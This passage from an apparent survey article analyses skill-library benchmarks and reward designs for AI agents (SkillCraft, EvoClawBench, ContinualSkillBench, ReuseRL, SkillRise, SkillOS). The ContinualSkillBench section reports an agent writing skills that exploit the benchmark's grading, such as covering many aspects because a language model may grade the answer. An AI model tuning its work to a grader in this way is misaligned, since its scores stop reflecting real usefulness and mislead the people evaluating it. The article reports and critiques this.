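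The task pairs were fixed in advance, and some were closely related. A skill from putting two cans in a basket was used for putting cheese and butter in a basket, and a skill from placing one moka pot on a stove was used for placing two. Other pairs had less in common, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and putting a book in a caddy. A skill from the same task helped Sol much more, raising first-attempt success from 27.5% to 67.5% over 40 trials that excluded the starting position used to make the skill.

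Feng and colleagues found that text outperformed code on average, but that advantage doesn't extend to these robots. Removing the code from Sol's same-task skills and leaving the text reduced its success from 67.5% to 15.0%. With the same change, Opus went from 67.5% to 70.0%, a difference of one trial. RoboSkill's code came with written guidance, whereas Feng and colleagues made agents store either code or text.

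*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) also reports a larger gain on new tasks from a library of basic robot skills made during earlier tasks. Average success over eight tasks was 40.0% with the library and 21.3% without it. Two tasks gained 50 percentage points each and accounted for two thirds of the total improvement. Three tasks, including swapping two blocks, did not improve.

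## SkillCraft, EvoClawBench and ContinualSkillBench: benchmarks that keep the library

In the RoboSkill tests, a skill from the same task helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than a skill from another task. The result of testing an agent with a persistent library therefore depends heavily on which tasks come next. Three 2026 benchmarks use different kinds of task sequences. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, March 2026) gives agents tasks that repeat the same steps for several items. In *EvoClawBench* (July 2026), an agent writes a skill before or after its first attempt at a task, then uses it on that same task. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) runs agents through sequences of 100 different tasks.

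| | SkillCraft | EvoClawBench | ContinualSkillBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 126, in 21 families | 100, with 502 sub-problems | 500, in five streams |
| What persists | Scripts the agent saved | Skills the agent may no longer edit | Skills, earlier context and feedback |
| What comes next | Another item in the same task | The same task with the same files | A different task in the same field |
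| What counts | Success and tokens | Task score, tokens, dollars and time | Average score |

### Tasks that repeat their own steps

Chen and colleagues built most of their 21 families around public data services, on subjects such as recipes, weather and dog breeds. Each family has three easy tasks, two medium and one hard. An easy task needs nine tool calls, three for each of three items, and a hard task needs 25, five for each of five items. In one hard task, the agent must collect the project details, contributors, recent commits, branches and open issues of five code repositories.

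The baseline agent makes these calls one at a time. In the other arm, the agent can also save, list, read and run skills, which here are scripts that combine several tool calls:

1. The agent looks for a stored skill that fits the work and tries it.
2. If none fits, or the skill fails, the agent does the work with the ordinary tools.
3. It turns the successful calls into a script that takes the item's name as an input.
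4. A checker rejects scripts with syntax errors, as well as scripts whose output is mostly missing values or zeros. The agent can run the accepted script on other items.

The reuse rate is the average number of times the agent runs each saved skill, including runs in the task that produced it. Chen and colleagues tested eight models released in 2025.

| Difficulty | Items per task | Reuse rate, lowest to highest model | Average of the eight models |
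|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 4 | 2.7 to 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Hard | 5 | 3.0 to 4.9 | 4.2 |

An agent that writes one skill per task and runs it once for each item would score exactly 3, 4 and 5. The reuse therefore comes from the benchmark's design, and Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the greater repetition in harder tasks. The prompt also encourages reuse by recommending that the agent create a skill early when there are at least three items, which is true of every task.

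The file of saved skills is stored in the task's workspace, and Chen and colleagues describe copying it to other tasks only for a separate transfer test. So the main results appear to measure reuse within a task. Most of this reuse wouldn't count under Mak and colleagues' rule for the office tests, which requires the tool to come from an earlier task.

### Fewer tokens without a library

Skills cut GPT-5.2's token use by 79%, from 1.23 million tokens per task to 0.26 million, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 71%. MiniMax-M2.1, which already used few tokens, saved 11%. Success rose for every model, and the total rose from 764 of 1,008 attempts to 822. The token figures cover only tasks that the model solved both with and without skills. That is less than half of the benchmark for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which solved 55 tasks without skills and 56 with them.

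Most of the saving comes from combining tool calls in a script, which an agent can do without a library. When the agent calls tools one at a time, the model has to read each result in full and often copies part of it into the next call. A script passes results directly from one call to the next and returns only the fields that the task needs.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 48 tasks by having agents write scripts with hard-coded item names, run them once and discard them.

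| Model | Set-up | Tasks solved (of 48) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One call at a time | 47 | 1.72M |
| | Saved skills | 43 | 0.34M |
| | Single-use scripts | 46 | 0.16M |
| GPT-5.2 | One call at a time | 45 | 1.18M |
| | Saved skills | 43 | 0.26M |
| | Single-use scripts | 41 | 0.06M |

On these tasks, agents used two to four times as many tokens with saved skills as with single-use scripts, which almost any current agent can write. Claude solved three more tasks with single-use scripts than with saved skills, while GPT-5.2 solved two fewer.

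Chen and colleagues conclude that single-use scripts are the better choice when a pattern is unlikely to recur. But patterns recurred often in these tasks, and the scripts still used fewer tokens. A loop inside one script can process all five items, so repetition within a task doesn't require a stored tool. Storing one can help only when the same work comes up again after the script is gone.

### Carrying the skills to another task

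In the transfer test, the agent first made skills on tasks of one difficulty. Chen and colleagues then froze the library, so the agent could use the skills but not change or add to them, and gave the agent tasks of another difficulty from the same family. The token changes below are relative to the agent without skills and exclude the tokens used to make the skills.

| Skills made on → used on | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks solved | Tokens | Gemini 3 Pro: tasks solved | Tokens |
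|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy → hard | 20 → 21 of 21 | −19% | 16 → 19 of 21 | −41% |
| Hard → easy | 60 → 60 of 63 | −35% | 55 → 60 of 63 | −35% |
| Hard → hard | 20 → 20 of 21 | −76% | 16 → 21 of 21 | −42% |

The paper's text describes the last row as a transfer to different hard tasks, but each family has only one hard task, so the row must show the same tasks again, as the caption states. Claude's saving was 76% when it repeated a task and 19% when it moved from easy tasks to a hard one, probably because a skill from an easy task makes three calls per item and the hard task needs five. Gemini's savings hardly varied, so the pattern may not be general.

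Freezing the library isolates the value of the skills in it, but it also stops the agent from extending a skill that almost fits, as a real agent would. On hard tasks, Claude used about 1.56 million tokens with frozen skills from easy tasks, and about 0.44 million when it started without them and could write its own skill. The two averages may cover slightly different tasks, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

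The quality of the skills also mattered. Four models used each other's skills on eight hard tasks. Claude's skills cut token use by 54% to 81% whichever model ran them, while MiniMax's skills cut it by as much as 18% or raised it by as much as 48%.

Letting skills call other skills lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 90% to 79% and more than doubled its token use compared with single-level skills. In one failure, a low-level skill returned an empty field for a rare dog breed, and the two skills built on it crashed. In DreamCoder, deeper libraries were associated with better results, but DreamCoder admitted a routine only if it fitted programs that already worked, whereas SkillCraft's checker can miss a bug that appears only with unusual inputs.

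### The same task a second time

Each EvoClawBench task contains several similar sub-problems, such as converting a batch of data files or reviewing five pieces of code for security flaws. The agent works in one of three modes:

- **No skill.** The agent solves the task directly and may not create skills.
- **Skill first.** The agent reads the task and writes one or more skills without solving it. A new session then solves the task with those skills.
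- **Skill afterwards.** The agent solves the task without skills. A program grades the result and saves a summary that includes the task, the grading criteria, the score, and extracts from the output. The agent writes skills from this summary, and a new session solves the task again with them.

The new session starts in a fresh workspace that contains the skills but none of the earlier output. A program compares the skill files before and after the run and flags any edit.

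The second attempt starts in a fresh workspace but has the same instructions and input files as the first, and the agent wrote the skill after seeing how the grader marks that exact task. A skill that only recorded the right answers would do very well. In Piao and colleagues' terms, improvement on the second attempt is a training gain, which is not evidence of a test gain. Rules that hard-coded one task's column names did badly on their held-out tasks but would do no harm here. The limitations section of *EvoClawBench* also warns against reading the results as evidence that skills generalize to new tasks.

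Even with this advantage, the gains were small. The benchmark ran five models in two harnesses, OpenClaw and nanobot, once per task and mode. The table shows the average scores in nanobot.

| Model | No skill | Skill first | Skill afterwards | Skills written, first / afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 101 / 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.5% | 99 / 99 |
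| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 100 / 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 27 / 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5% | 59.9% | 54.3% | 70 / 39 |

The largest gain was MiniMax's 3.5 points. In OpenClaw, every model scored below 20% without skills. With skills written afterwards, three models' scores changed by no more than 0.3 points, while GPT-5.4 fell to about 1% and DeepSeek to zero.

*EvoClawBench* attributes most of the losses to skills that were poor or didn't fit. That can't explain the three worst results of the "skill afterwards" mode, DeepSeek's in both harnesses and GPT-5.4's in OpenClaw, because those agents wrote no skills. A second attempt without skills should score about as well as the first, so a fall from 78% to 1% suggests that some step of the procedure failed.

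A small control experiment also makes the gains hard to interpret. On four tasks, the average score was 54.2% with no skill, 58.3% with a skill written first, 55.8% with an irrelevant skill and 74.1% with an empty skill. An empty skill contains no information, so its higher score must come from the different prompt or from chance, either of which could also produce a gain of 3.5 points.

For the three models whose ratios the paper gives in both modes, the whole procedure used between 2.6 and 4.8 times as many tokens as solving the task directly. Reusing the skills could recover only the time spent on them. On the 12 tasks where reuse would never have recovered the tokens or dollars, it would have recovered the time after 14 uses if the agent wrote the skills first, and after nine if it wrote them afterwards.

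### A hundred different tasks in a row

ContinualSkillBench comes closer to a working agent's situation, because the next task is a new one. From about 30,000 tasks in existing benchmarks, Guan and colleagues selected 100 in each of five fields (healthcare, law, finance, mathematics and office work). In each field, GPT-5.4 judged for 200 pairs of tasks whether doing one would help with the other. The researchers then ordered the tasks from easy to hard and, within each level, gave priority to tasks that should help many others. The finance stream begins with finding a cash figure in a table, moves on to growth rates, and later requires a program that computes a company's cost of capital.

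Each task has three turns. The agent receives the task and a list of its skills, does the work, and then reads the grader's feedback and creates or revises skills. It also keeps the context and feedback from earlier tasks. In the comparison run, the agent starts each task with its history and library reset.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 each worked through all five streams. Scores run from 0 to 1. On tasks where both runs produced a valid output, the agent scored higher in the stream in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, by an average of 0.078. Across all tasks, it scored higher in 13 combinations, by an average of 0.071. Healthcare had the largest average gain, at 0.149, and average gains in the other fields were between 0.052 and 0.076.

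These averages cover all 100 tasks, so they don't show whether the agent kept improving. If the library drove the gain, the gain should be near zero at the start, when the library holds little, and larger towards the end. Checking this requires plotting the gain over the comparison run against position in the stream. Raw scores aren't enough, because the tasks also get harder.

### Context and feedback without the skills

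The agent in the stream has skills, context and feedback, all of which the comparison agent lacks. To isolate the effect of skills, Guan and colleagues ran two of the models through the same sequence with the context and feedback but without letting them create or change skills. The table shows scores averaged over law, finance and healthcare.

| Model | Each task alone | Context and feedback | Context, feedback and skills |
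|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.466 | 0.605 | 0.602 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.472 | 0.565 | 0.562 |

The agent achieves the whole gain even when it cannot build a library. Someone who ran only the conditions in the first and last columns would wrongly credit the skills with 0.09 to 0.14 points. Detecting this error requires running the same sequence with everything except the skills.

Despite the tie, the results differed by type of task. On tasks with one exact answer, the agent did better with skills in five of the six combinations of model and field and equally well in the other. On open-ended tasks, which a language model grades against a list of criteria, it did better without skills in five of the six. Guan and colleagues suggest that written procedures help when the output has to follow strict rules, but that on other tasks they keep the agent too close to earlier answers.

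Some of what the agents learned was about the benchmark itself. In a skill for medical questions, Opus instructed the agent to write the output file first because some turns get cut off, and advised covering several aspects of a question because a language model may be grading the answer. Such advice can raise scores on every later task in the stream but have no value in a clinic.

Guan and colleagues also replaced the skills with a search that retrieved extracts from earlier runs. They tested this only with Opus on healthcare, which is too little evidence to rank retrieval against skills. The average score over all tasks was 0.422 for tasks done alone, 0.574 with retrieval, 0.631 with skills, and 0.658 with context and feedback but no skills. Retrieval gave about three quarters of the gain from skills. The difference was smaller on tasks with valid outputs in both runs, where retrieval scored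 0.617 and skills scored 0.635.

### Fewer skills, better kept

GPT-5.3-Codex ended with 205 skills across the five streams and GPT-4o with 384. GPT-5.3-Codex used its skills more often in later tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini rated its skill files 7.94 on average, compared with 5.68 for GPT-4o's. Guan and colleagues conclude that the weaker model stores fragments instead of merging related experience into general procedures. They present this as one reason weaker models benefit less reliably from a long sequence.

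The scores only partly support "less reliably". GPT-5.3-Codex gained more on average (0.098, compared with 0.077 for GPT-4o), and when every task is counted it improved in all five fields, while GPT-4o fell by 0.006 in law. But GPT-5.3-Codex's lead comes entirely from healthcare, where it gained 0.240. Averaged over the other four fields, GPT-4o gained 0.090 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.063.

The two models also differ in much more than library size. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is far weaker, and a weak model may write worse skills, write more of them and gain less from them without any of these causing another. The quality rating adds little, because a skill with invalid formatting gets zero however good its advice is. A better test would have one model work through the same stream twice, once with a limit on the number of skills. Another reason for caution is that runs with and without skills tied,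 which leaves little benefit for a tidier library to explain.

### When the share of repeating tasks changes

The three benchmarks could lead to different conclusions about the same agent. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks without its library. With the library, it solves 80% of the tasks that resemble an earlier one, and saves 30,000 tokens on each. On all other tasks, irrelevant skills lower its success rate to 57%, and it uses an extra 10,000 tokens reading and writing skills.

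| Share of tasks that resemble an earlier one | Change in success | Change in tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.7 pp | +6,000 |
| 20% | +1.6 pp | +2,000 |
| 50% | +8.5 pp | −10,000 |
| 100% | +20.0 pp | −30,000 |

The library starts to raise success when 13% of tasks resemble an earlier one, and to save tokens at 25%. Between those two points, it raises success but uses extra tokens, so its measured value depends on which of the two is scored. SkillCraft's main test and EvoClawBench both correspond to the bottom row, because every later use in them is a repeat.

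The same arithmetic explains why the overall gain in EconSkills was close to zero. The gain on familiar kinds of task and the loss on others would cancel out if about 37% of tasks were familiar, and the actual share was 42%. When researchers publish results for familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately, readers can work out the total for their own mix of work.

The share is harder to determine in a realistic stream. Guan and colleagues had a language model list the skills that each task requires, then counted the tasks that need at least one skill from earlier in the stream. The share was 60% when skill names had to match exactly, and between 64% and 79% when similar descriptions also counted, depending on how similar they had to be. Tasks that share a skill such as reading a table are also much less alike than repeated tasks.

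Other benchmarks fix in advance how their tasks resemble each other. In *Continual Learning Bench*, tasks within each of six fields share a hidden structure that the agent can learn, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) has agents learn skills from some instances of a task and tests them on others, which puts it between EvoClawBench and ContinualSkillBench. Learned skills helped more on tasks with a clear, reusable workflow than on open-ended tasks, where they could lower performance.

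### The order of the tasks

Task order affects how much an agent appears to learn, even when the tasks stay the same. With five kinds of task and four tasks of each kind, 15 of the 20 tasks repeat an earlier kind in any order. If the agent finishes one kind before starting the next, seven of the first ten tasks and eight of the last ten are repeats. If it cycles through the kinds, five of the first ten and all of the last ten are repeats. A researcher who measures learning by comparing the second half with the first would find a clear improvement when the same agent cycles through the kinds and hardly any when it finishes them one at a time.

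Task order affects which skills are available for each task when the library is growing, but not when it is frozen. In a growing library, an early mistake can also affect every later task. Feng and colleagues' averages barely changed when they reshuffled their tasks, but their original order was not arranged to encourage transfer.

Guan and colleagues' task order increased the overlap in skills only modestly. By one measure, the five preceding tasks covered 25.7% of the skills a task needs, compared with 20.4% in random orders. Most of the overlap therefore comes from choosing related tasks. Guan and colleagues compared lists of skills and did not run the agents on shuffled streams, so nobody knows how much of the gain depends on ordering the tasks from easy to hard.

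## Rewards computed from reuse or from later success

Researchers have also used measures of reuse and later success as training rewards. Most of the systems below are trained with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If three of eight attempts succeed and a success earns 1, the average is 0.375, so each success has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure has −0.375. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training.

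The designs below differ mainly in which results they add to the reward for the current attempt: those from other attempts in the batch, from a second agent's attempts at the same task, or from later tasks.

### Rewarding repeated patterns of action

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea that agents generalize better when their successful attempts share a few recurring patterns. Its method, ReuseRL, trains small models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. One of the test environments is ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks.

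Fixed rules translate every action in ALFWorld into one of five types: explore, take, transport, transform and deliver. An attempt to put a clean ladle on a countertop becomes explore, explore, take, transport, transform, transport, deliver. After each batch of attempts, a program builds a dictionary from the successful ones. It starts with the single types and merges frequent neighbors into phrases of up to four actions, keeping a merge only if it shortens the dictionary and the sequences combined. DreamCoder's score makes the same trade-off for code. The reward is

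$$r = R - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{success}]\,\frac{\text{seg}(s, C)}{T},$$

where *R* is 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, λ is 10, seg(*s*, *C*) is the smallest number of phrases from dictionary *C* that cover the sequence *s*, and *T* is the step limit, which is 50 in ALFWorld.

Suppose the dictionary contains "explore, take", "transport, transform" and "transport, deliver". The ladle attempt then takes four phrases and earns 10 − 10 × 4/50, or 9.2. If the dictionary had only single actions, the attempt would take seven phrases and earn 8.6. A successful attempt with 30 actions that match no phrase of two or more actions earns 4.

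A failed attempt earns 0 however repetitive it is, and its actions don't enter the dictionary. A success never earns less than a failure, but it also earns 0 if it uses all 50 steps without any longer phrase.

The reward favors repeated patterns of behavior, and the agent stores no tools. The dictionary is part of the training program, and the agent never sees it or calls anything in it. The reward depends on other successes from the same batch and up to 256 stored sequences from earlier batches, not on later tasks, so the method needs no extra attempts.

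Xu and colleagues compared ReuseRL with a success-only reward and with a reward that subtracts a penalty for every step. They also tested ReuseRL on a cooking game, where burning the food ends the attempt, and on Countdown, where the agent combines numbers to reach a target.

| Reward | ALFWorld, scenes like those in training | ALFWorld, other scenes | Cooking | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 84.3% | 79.9% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
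| Success and length penalty | 96.4% | 91.8% | 64.0% | 77.0% |
| ReuseRL | 97.1% | 93.3% | 81.7% | 80.4% |

In ALFWorld, a plain length penalty achieves almost all of ReuseRL's gain over the success-only reward. ReuseRL beats the penalty by one scene out of 140 and two out of 134. Agents there fail only by running out of steps, so any reward for brevity helps. The cooking game gives better evidence for the dictionary. Agents trained with the length penalty often cooked ingredients that were already cooked, and burned food accounted for 74% of their failures, compared with 21% for agents trained with the success-only reward.

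A control on Countdown that replaced the meaningful action types with random ones still reached 75.2%, keeping more than half of ReuseRL's gain over the success-only reward. The rest of the gain depended on meaningful action types, which the researchers wrote by hand for each environment. ReuseRL's lead over the length penalty on Countdown shrank as model size increased, from 3.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.0 at 7 billion.

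Rewarding common patterns can also work against rare ones. In the cooking game, the stored sequences came mostly from easy recipes, and the agent solved 9.0% of the hard recipes with them and 18.5% without them. But on Countdown, removing the stored sequences cut the score to 68.9%, about the same as with the success-only reward.

### Testing a skill on the task it was written for

Other researchers train a model to write skills and reward it according to how a separate agent performs with them. Vishe, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-R1*, trained Qwen3-4B to write skills for GPT-4o-mini, which stayed frozen, meaning that training didn't change it. GPT-4o-mini attempts a task several times with a starting skill, and a program checks the answers. The writer reads the attempts and their results and revises the skill, and the cycle repeats over several generations. The advantage of attempt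 *i* in generation *g* is

$$A = \big(r_g^{(i)} - \bar r_g\big) + \lambda\,\big(\bar r_g - \bar r_{g-1}\big),$$

where $\bar r_g$ is the average reward of all the attempts with that generation's skill.

The first bracket gives little information about the skill's quality, because every attempt in a generation uses the same skill. If three of four attempts succeed, each success is 0.25 above the average and the failure is 0.75 below it, so the four values sum to zero. In the published objective, they all multiply the same term for the skill, so they cancel unless the update is large enough to reach a preset limit. The second bracket provides the useful signal, because it measures whether the revised skill beat the previous one. If the previous skill led to one success in four, the revised skill gets credit for an improvement of 0.5, multiplied by λ.

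Every attempt is at the task the model wrote the skill for. A skill that helps only with that task gets the same reward as one that also helps with a hundred others, so the reward doesn't measure transfer.

| Set-up | GAIA (165 tasks) | WebWalker (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no skills | 6.1% | 2% |
| Several generations, untrained writer | 30.9% | 19% |
| Ordinary GRPO, without the generations | 29.7% | 22% |
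| Skill-R1 | 41.8% | 26% |

GAIA tasks require reading documents and web pages, and WebWalker tasks require following links across websites. Most of the gain over using no skills came without training the writer, from starting skills that Claude Opus 4.6 distilled from ten tasks and from revisions made after checking earlier answers. Training the writer added 18 solved tasks on GAIA and seven on WebWalker. The writer learned during these runs, so the scores appear to include tasks it trained on.

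Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Write, Execute, Refine*, also trained Qwen3-4B as the writer, with GPT-4o as the frozen agent, but tested the skills on held-out tasks. For each training task, the writer drafts four revisions of a skill, and GPT-4o attempts that same task twice with each. The reward for a draft is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\big(\alpha I_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{length}}\big).$$

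$R_{\text{task}}$ is the number of successes, from 0 to 2. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the draft has the right format, and its weight α falls from 1.5 to 1 early in training. $R_{\text{length}}$ is between 0 and 1 and discourages the writer from reasoning at length. Format and length can together contribute up to 0.83 to the reward and task success up to 0.67, but GRPO compares the four drafts, so any term on which all four score the same cancels out.

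Training runs in three phases. After each phase, the method keeps the drafts that led to one success and one failure in two attempts. The writer then sees both attempts and revises the skill to preserve what worked and prevent the failure. If GPT-4o succeeds with a skill half of the time, the two attempts produce one success and one failure in 50% of cases, but at a 90% success rate they do so in only 18%.

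The reward does not use held-out tasks. For the final test, the trained writer revises the skills for the training tasks twice, and GPT-5.5 merges them into one skill per domain. GPT-4o then uses the merged skill on new tasks. BFCL tests sequences of function calls, and τ²-bench tests customer service.

| Method | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 68.8% | 46.9% |
| Starting skills from GPT-5.1 | 67.3% | 47.7% |
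| Revised by untrained Qwen3-4B | 66.6% | 40.4% |
| Skill-R1 | 71.9% | 41.5% |
| SkillOpt | 75.3% | 52.2% |
| Write, Execute, Refine | 76.6% | 52.9% |

Training the writer raised scores on held-out tasks by 10.0 and 12.5 points over the untrained writer, although its reward came only from training tasks. The procedure also encourages generality through its prompt, which forbids details such as specific identifiers and argument values, and its merging step, which combines lessons from many tasks. With three other merging models, the BFCL score was 73.9% to 74.6%, slightly below that of SkillOpt, which doesn't train a model.

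Skill-R1 scored 5.4 points lower on τ²-bench than with no skill, but it made large gains on GAIA. The agent, the benchmark and the merging step all differ, so this doesn't prove that a same-task reward causes poor transfer. Neither experiment shows what a writer would gain from a reward based on other tasks.

### Rewarding only the right answer

Rewarding a model for using an existing skill is easier than rewarding it for writing one, because the benefit appears in the current task. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained single models to both find and use skills, keeping the skill library and its search engine fixed. The model writes a short description of the skill to look for, reads the skill that the search engine returns, and continues with its answer. It can also answer without searching.

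The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for retrieving the "gold" skill that a benchmark marks as right. Luo and colleagues omit this bonus because gold labels are hard to obtain at scale, and because rewarding one predefined choice could discourage the model from trying other skills that would also work. In their comparison of search engines, better retrieval led to only part of the expected gain in task success.

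The outcome reward can still encourage useful retrieval. Suppose four of eight attempts at a question retrieve a skill and three of them succeed, while one of the other four succeeds. The average reward is 0.5, so the attempts with retrieval have an average advantage of +0.25 and those without have −0.25. If both groups succeeded equally often, retrieval would have no average advantage. This only approximates a comparison with and without the skill because the model chooses when to search, which creates the same selection problem as in the office tests.

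An outcome reward also has no effect when every attempt fails. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues first had the model imitate examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The examples included a search only for questions that the smaller model had failed to answer alone. Across five benchmarks, the fully trained models improved on the original Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 66.59% and 34.82%, presumably in relative terms. Those gains reflect both the imitation stage and the reward.

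### Rewarding an edit by the tasks that follow

To reward a model for writing skills that transfer, training has to include later tasks. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, Qwen3-4B in the main tests, both to solve tasks and to maintain a text document of skills. Each training sequence has three different tasks from the same family, ordered from easy to hard. The document starts empty, and the model rewrites it after the first and second tasks. Nothing else carries over from one task to the next.

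Solving a task earns the reward for that task alone. Rewriting the document after task *i* earns

$$G_i = \sum_{j=i+1}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j,$$

where *K* is the number of tasks in the sequence, $r_j$ is the reward on task *j*, and γ is 0.6, which gives less weight to later tasks. The first rewrite therefore earns 0.6 times the result on the second task plus 0.36 times the result on the third. The second rewrite earns 0.6 times the result on the third. Each sequence runs eight times, and GRPO compares only rewrites made at the same position.

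A single result is a noisy measure of a rewrite's quality. If the model solves each later task half of the time and a good first rewrite raises this to 60%, the expected reward rises by 0.096, but luck on the two later tasks gives the reward a standard deviation of about 0.35. Eight trials are too few to identify the better rewrites reliably, so training depends on averaging over 256 rewrites per update and up to 150 updates.

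Lu and colleagues gave every trained method 384 task attempts per update and tested on 128 held-out tasks in each of three environments: a simulated shop, simulated science experiments and ALFWorld. GiGPO, the strongest of the other methods, assigns credit to individual steps as well as whole attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, success only | 79.7% | 75.8% | 42.2% |
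| GiGPO | 83.6% | 77.3% | 46.1% |
| SkillRise | 85.9% | 84.4% | 54.6% |

The success rates in the table are for the first attempt. In the test, later attempts at the same task reuse the document, so the first attempt apparently starts with an empty one. If so, SkillRise's lead shows that training on sequences produced a better solver, but it isn't evidence that stored skills helped.

The evidence that the document itself helps is weaker. A version of SkillRise with the same task sequences but no rewriting ended with a training score on ALFWorld about three points lower than full SkillRise, while ordinary GRPO ended more than six points lower. So roughly half of the gain over GRPO didn't require a document. When the document was carried through sequences of held-out tasks, success rose from 83.6% in sequences of two to 87.5% in sequences of six, a difference of five tasks out of 128.

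Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.7 changed the results by only about one point. At 0.3, the third task counts for less than a quarter of the first rewrite's reward, so in such short sequences the model may learn roughly as much from the next task as from later ones.

### Training only the keeper of the library

In SkillOS, Ouyang and colleagues separated two jobs that SkillRise combines, solving tasks and managing the skill library. A frozen model solves the tasks, and training changes only a second model, the curator, which adds, revises and deletes skills. The curator reads each attempt along with the frozen model's own judgment of whether it succeeded. During training, both models are versions of Qwen3-8B.

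Each training example is a group of related tasks. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro labels each problem with topics and common pitfalls, and problems with similar labels form a group. For ALFWorld and WebShop, the existing task types serve as labels. The library is empty at the start of each group, and the reward for the whole sequence of edits is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{quality}} + 0.05\, r_{\text{short}}.$$

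- $r_{\text{task}}$ is the average success on every task in the group except the first, which comes before any edit.
- $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of the curator's commands that run without an error.
- $r_{\text{quality}}$ is another model's rating of the skills.
- $r_{\text{short}}$ is higher when the library is short compared with the text that the curator read.

Later success and valid commands have equal weight, but $r_{\text{valid}}$ has no effect once every attempt in a GRPO group uses valid commands. The formula does not include how often the frozen model uses a skill.

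The trained curator also worked with models that were not used in its training. The table shows success on 140 ALFWorld tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Model solving the tasks | No library | Untrained curator | Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator | Trained curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 53.1% | 50.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5% | 59.8% | 63.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 70.7% | 79.3% | 80.2% |

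With Qwen3-8B, having a library at all added 5.2 points, and training the curator added another 8.1. The trained curator also outperformed the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as a curator, though by only 0.9 points when Gemini also solved the tasks.

Grouping related tasks mattered more than the extra terms in the reward. Training on random sequences instead of related tasks lowered success from 61.2% to 57.3%. Removing the quality rating lowered it to 58.6%, and removing the reward for brevity lowered it to 60.0%. These differences are uncertain because the full system's results had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across runs. The comparison also lacks a version trained on later success alone, which would show the combined effect of the three extra terms.

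### Finding the edit that deserves the credit

SkillOS gives every edit in a sequence the same advantage. If the curator writes one excellent skill and nine useless ones in a sequence that goes well, training makes all ten edits more likely. SkillRise separates edits by position, but the credit each one gets still depends partly on later edits and on luck.

*EASE* (2026) narrows this down with two tests for each edit to a library. First, the edit has to touch a skill that the search returns for a later task, or would have returned without the edit. The latter case matters for deletions, since the search can't return a deleted skill. Second, the agent's behavior on at least one of those tasks has to differ from its behavior without skills by more than a set amount.

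An edit that changed nothing later therefore gets no credit. But the second test measures the effect of the skills the agent received, and one edit may have contributed little to that effect, so *EASE* describes the tests as approximate attribution. A change in behavior isn't necessarily an improvement, so the method still relies on task results to distinguish good edits from bad ones.

*SEARL* (2026) trains the agent that makes the tools together with the memory that holds them. The agent plans subtasks, retrieves tools from a graph and acts, while the system collects any new tools separately until the batch of attempts ends. The system then updates the graph, computes an advantage for the steps associated with each tool, and updates the agent. This gives finer credit than one reward for the whole attempt. However, each round of the published algorithm starts with an empty record of attempts,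 so success in a later round can't add to the reward of the attempt that created a tool, even if the success depended on that tool.

A more direct approach is to test an edit on separate tasks. SkillMaster, by Peng and colleagues, compares results on probe tasks to estimate what a change to a skill contributed. This is closer to a library ablation than the other designs, but it requires additional attempts for every change it tests.

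### Extra attempts

The number of additional attempts depends on whether the later tasks also serve another purpose. SkillRise needs no more task attempts than ordinary GRPO, because its 384 attempts per update provide 384 rewards for solving and also determine the rewards for the 256 rewrites. The rewrites still use computation, which the comparison with GRPO doesn't equalize. On ALFWorld with the same hardware, RetroAgent took 6.0 times as long as SkillRise and matched its 85.9% success rate, while SkillRL took 4.3 times as long and scored 12.5 points lower. Both of these systems have separate stages for extracting and retrieving experience.

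With a frozen agent, the attempts train only the writer or curator:

| System | What receives the reward | Attempts needed for one reward |
|---|---|---|
| ReuseRL | One attempt | That attempt |
| Write, Execute, Refine | One skill | Two attempts at the same task |
| SkillRise | One rewrite | One or two later attempts, which also train the solver |
| SkillOS | A whole sequence of edits | One attempt at each task in the group |

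If a SkillOS group contained ten tasks and GRPO compared eight sequences, the frozen model would make 80 attempts to produce eight rewards. Training on 16 H100 GPUs took about three days for ALFWorld (about 48 GPU-days) and about five for WebShop (about 80 GPU-days).

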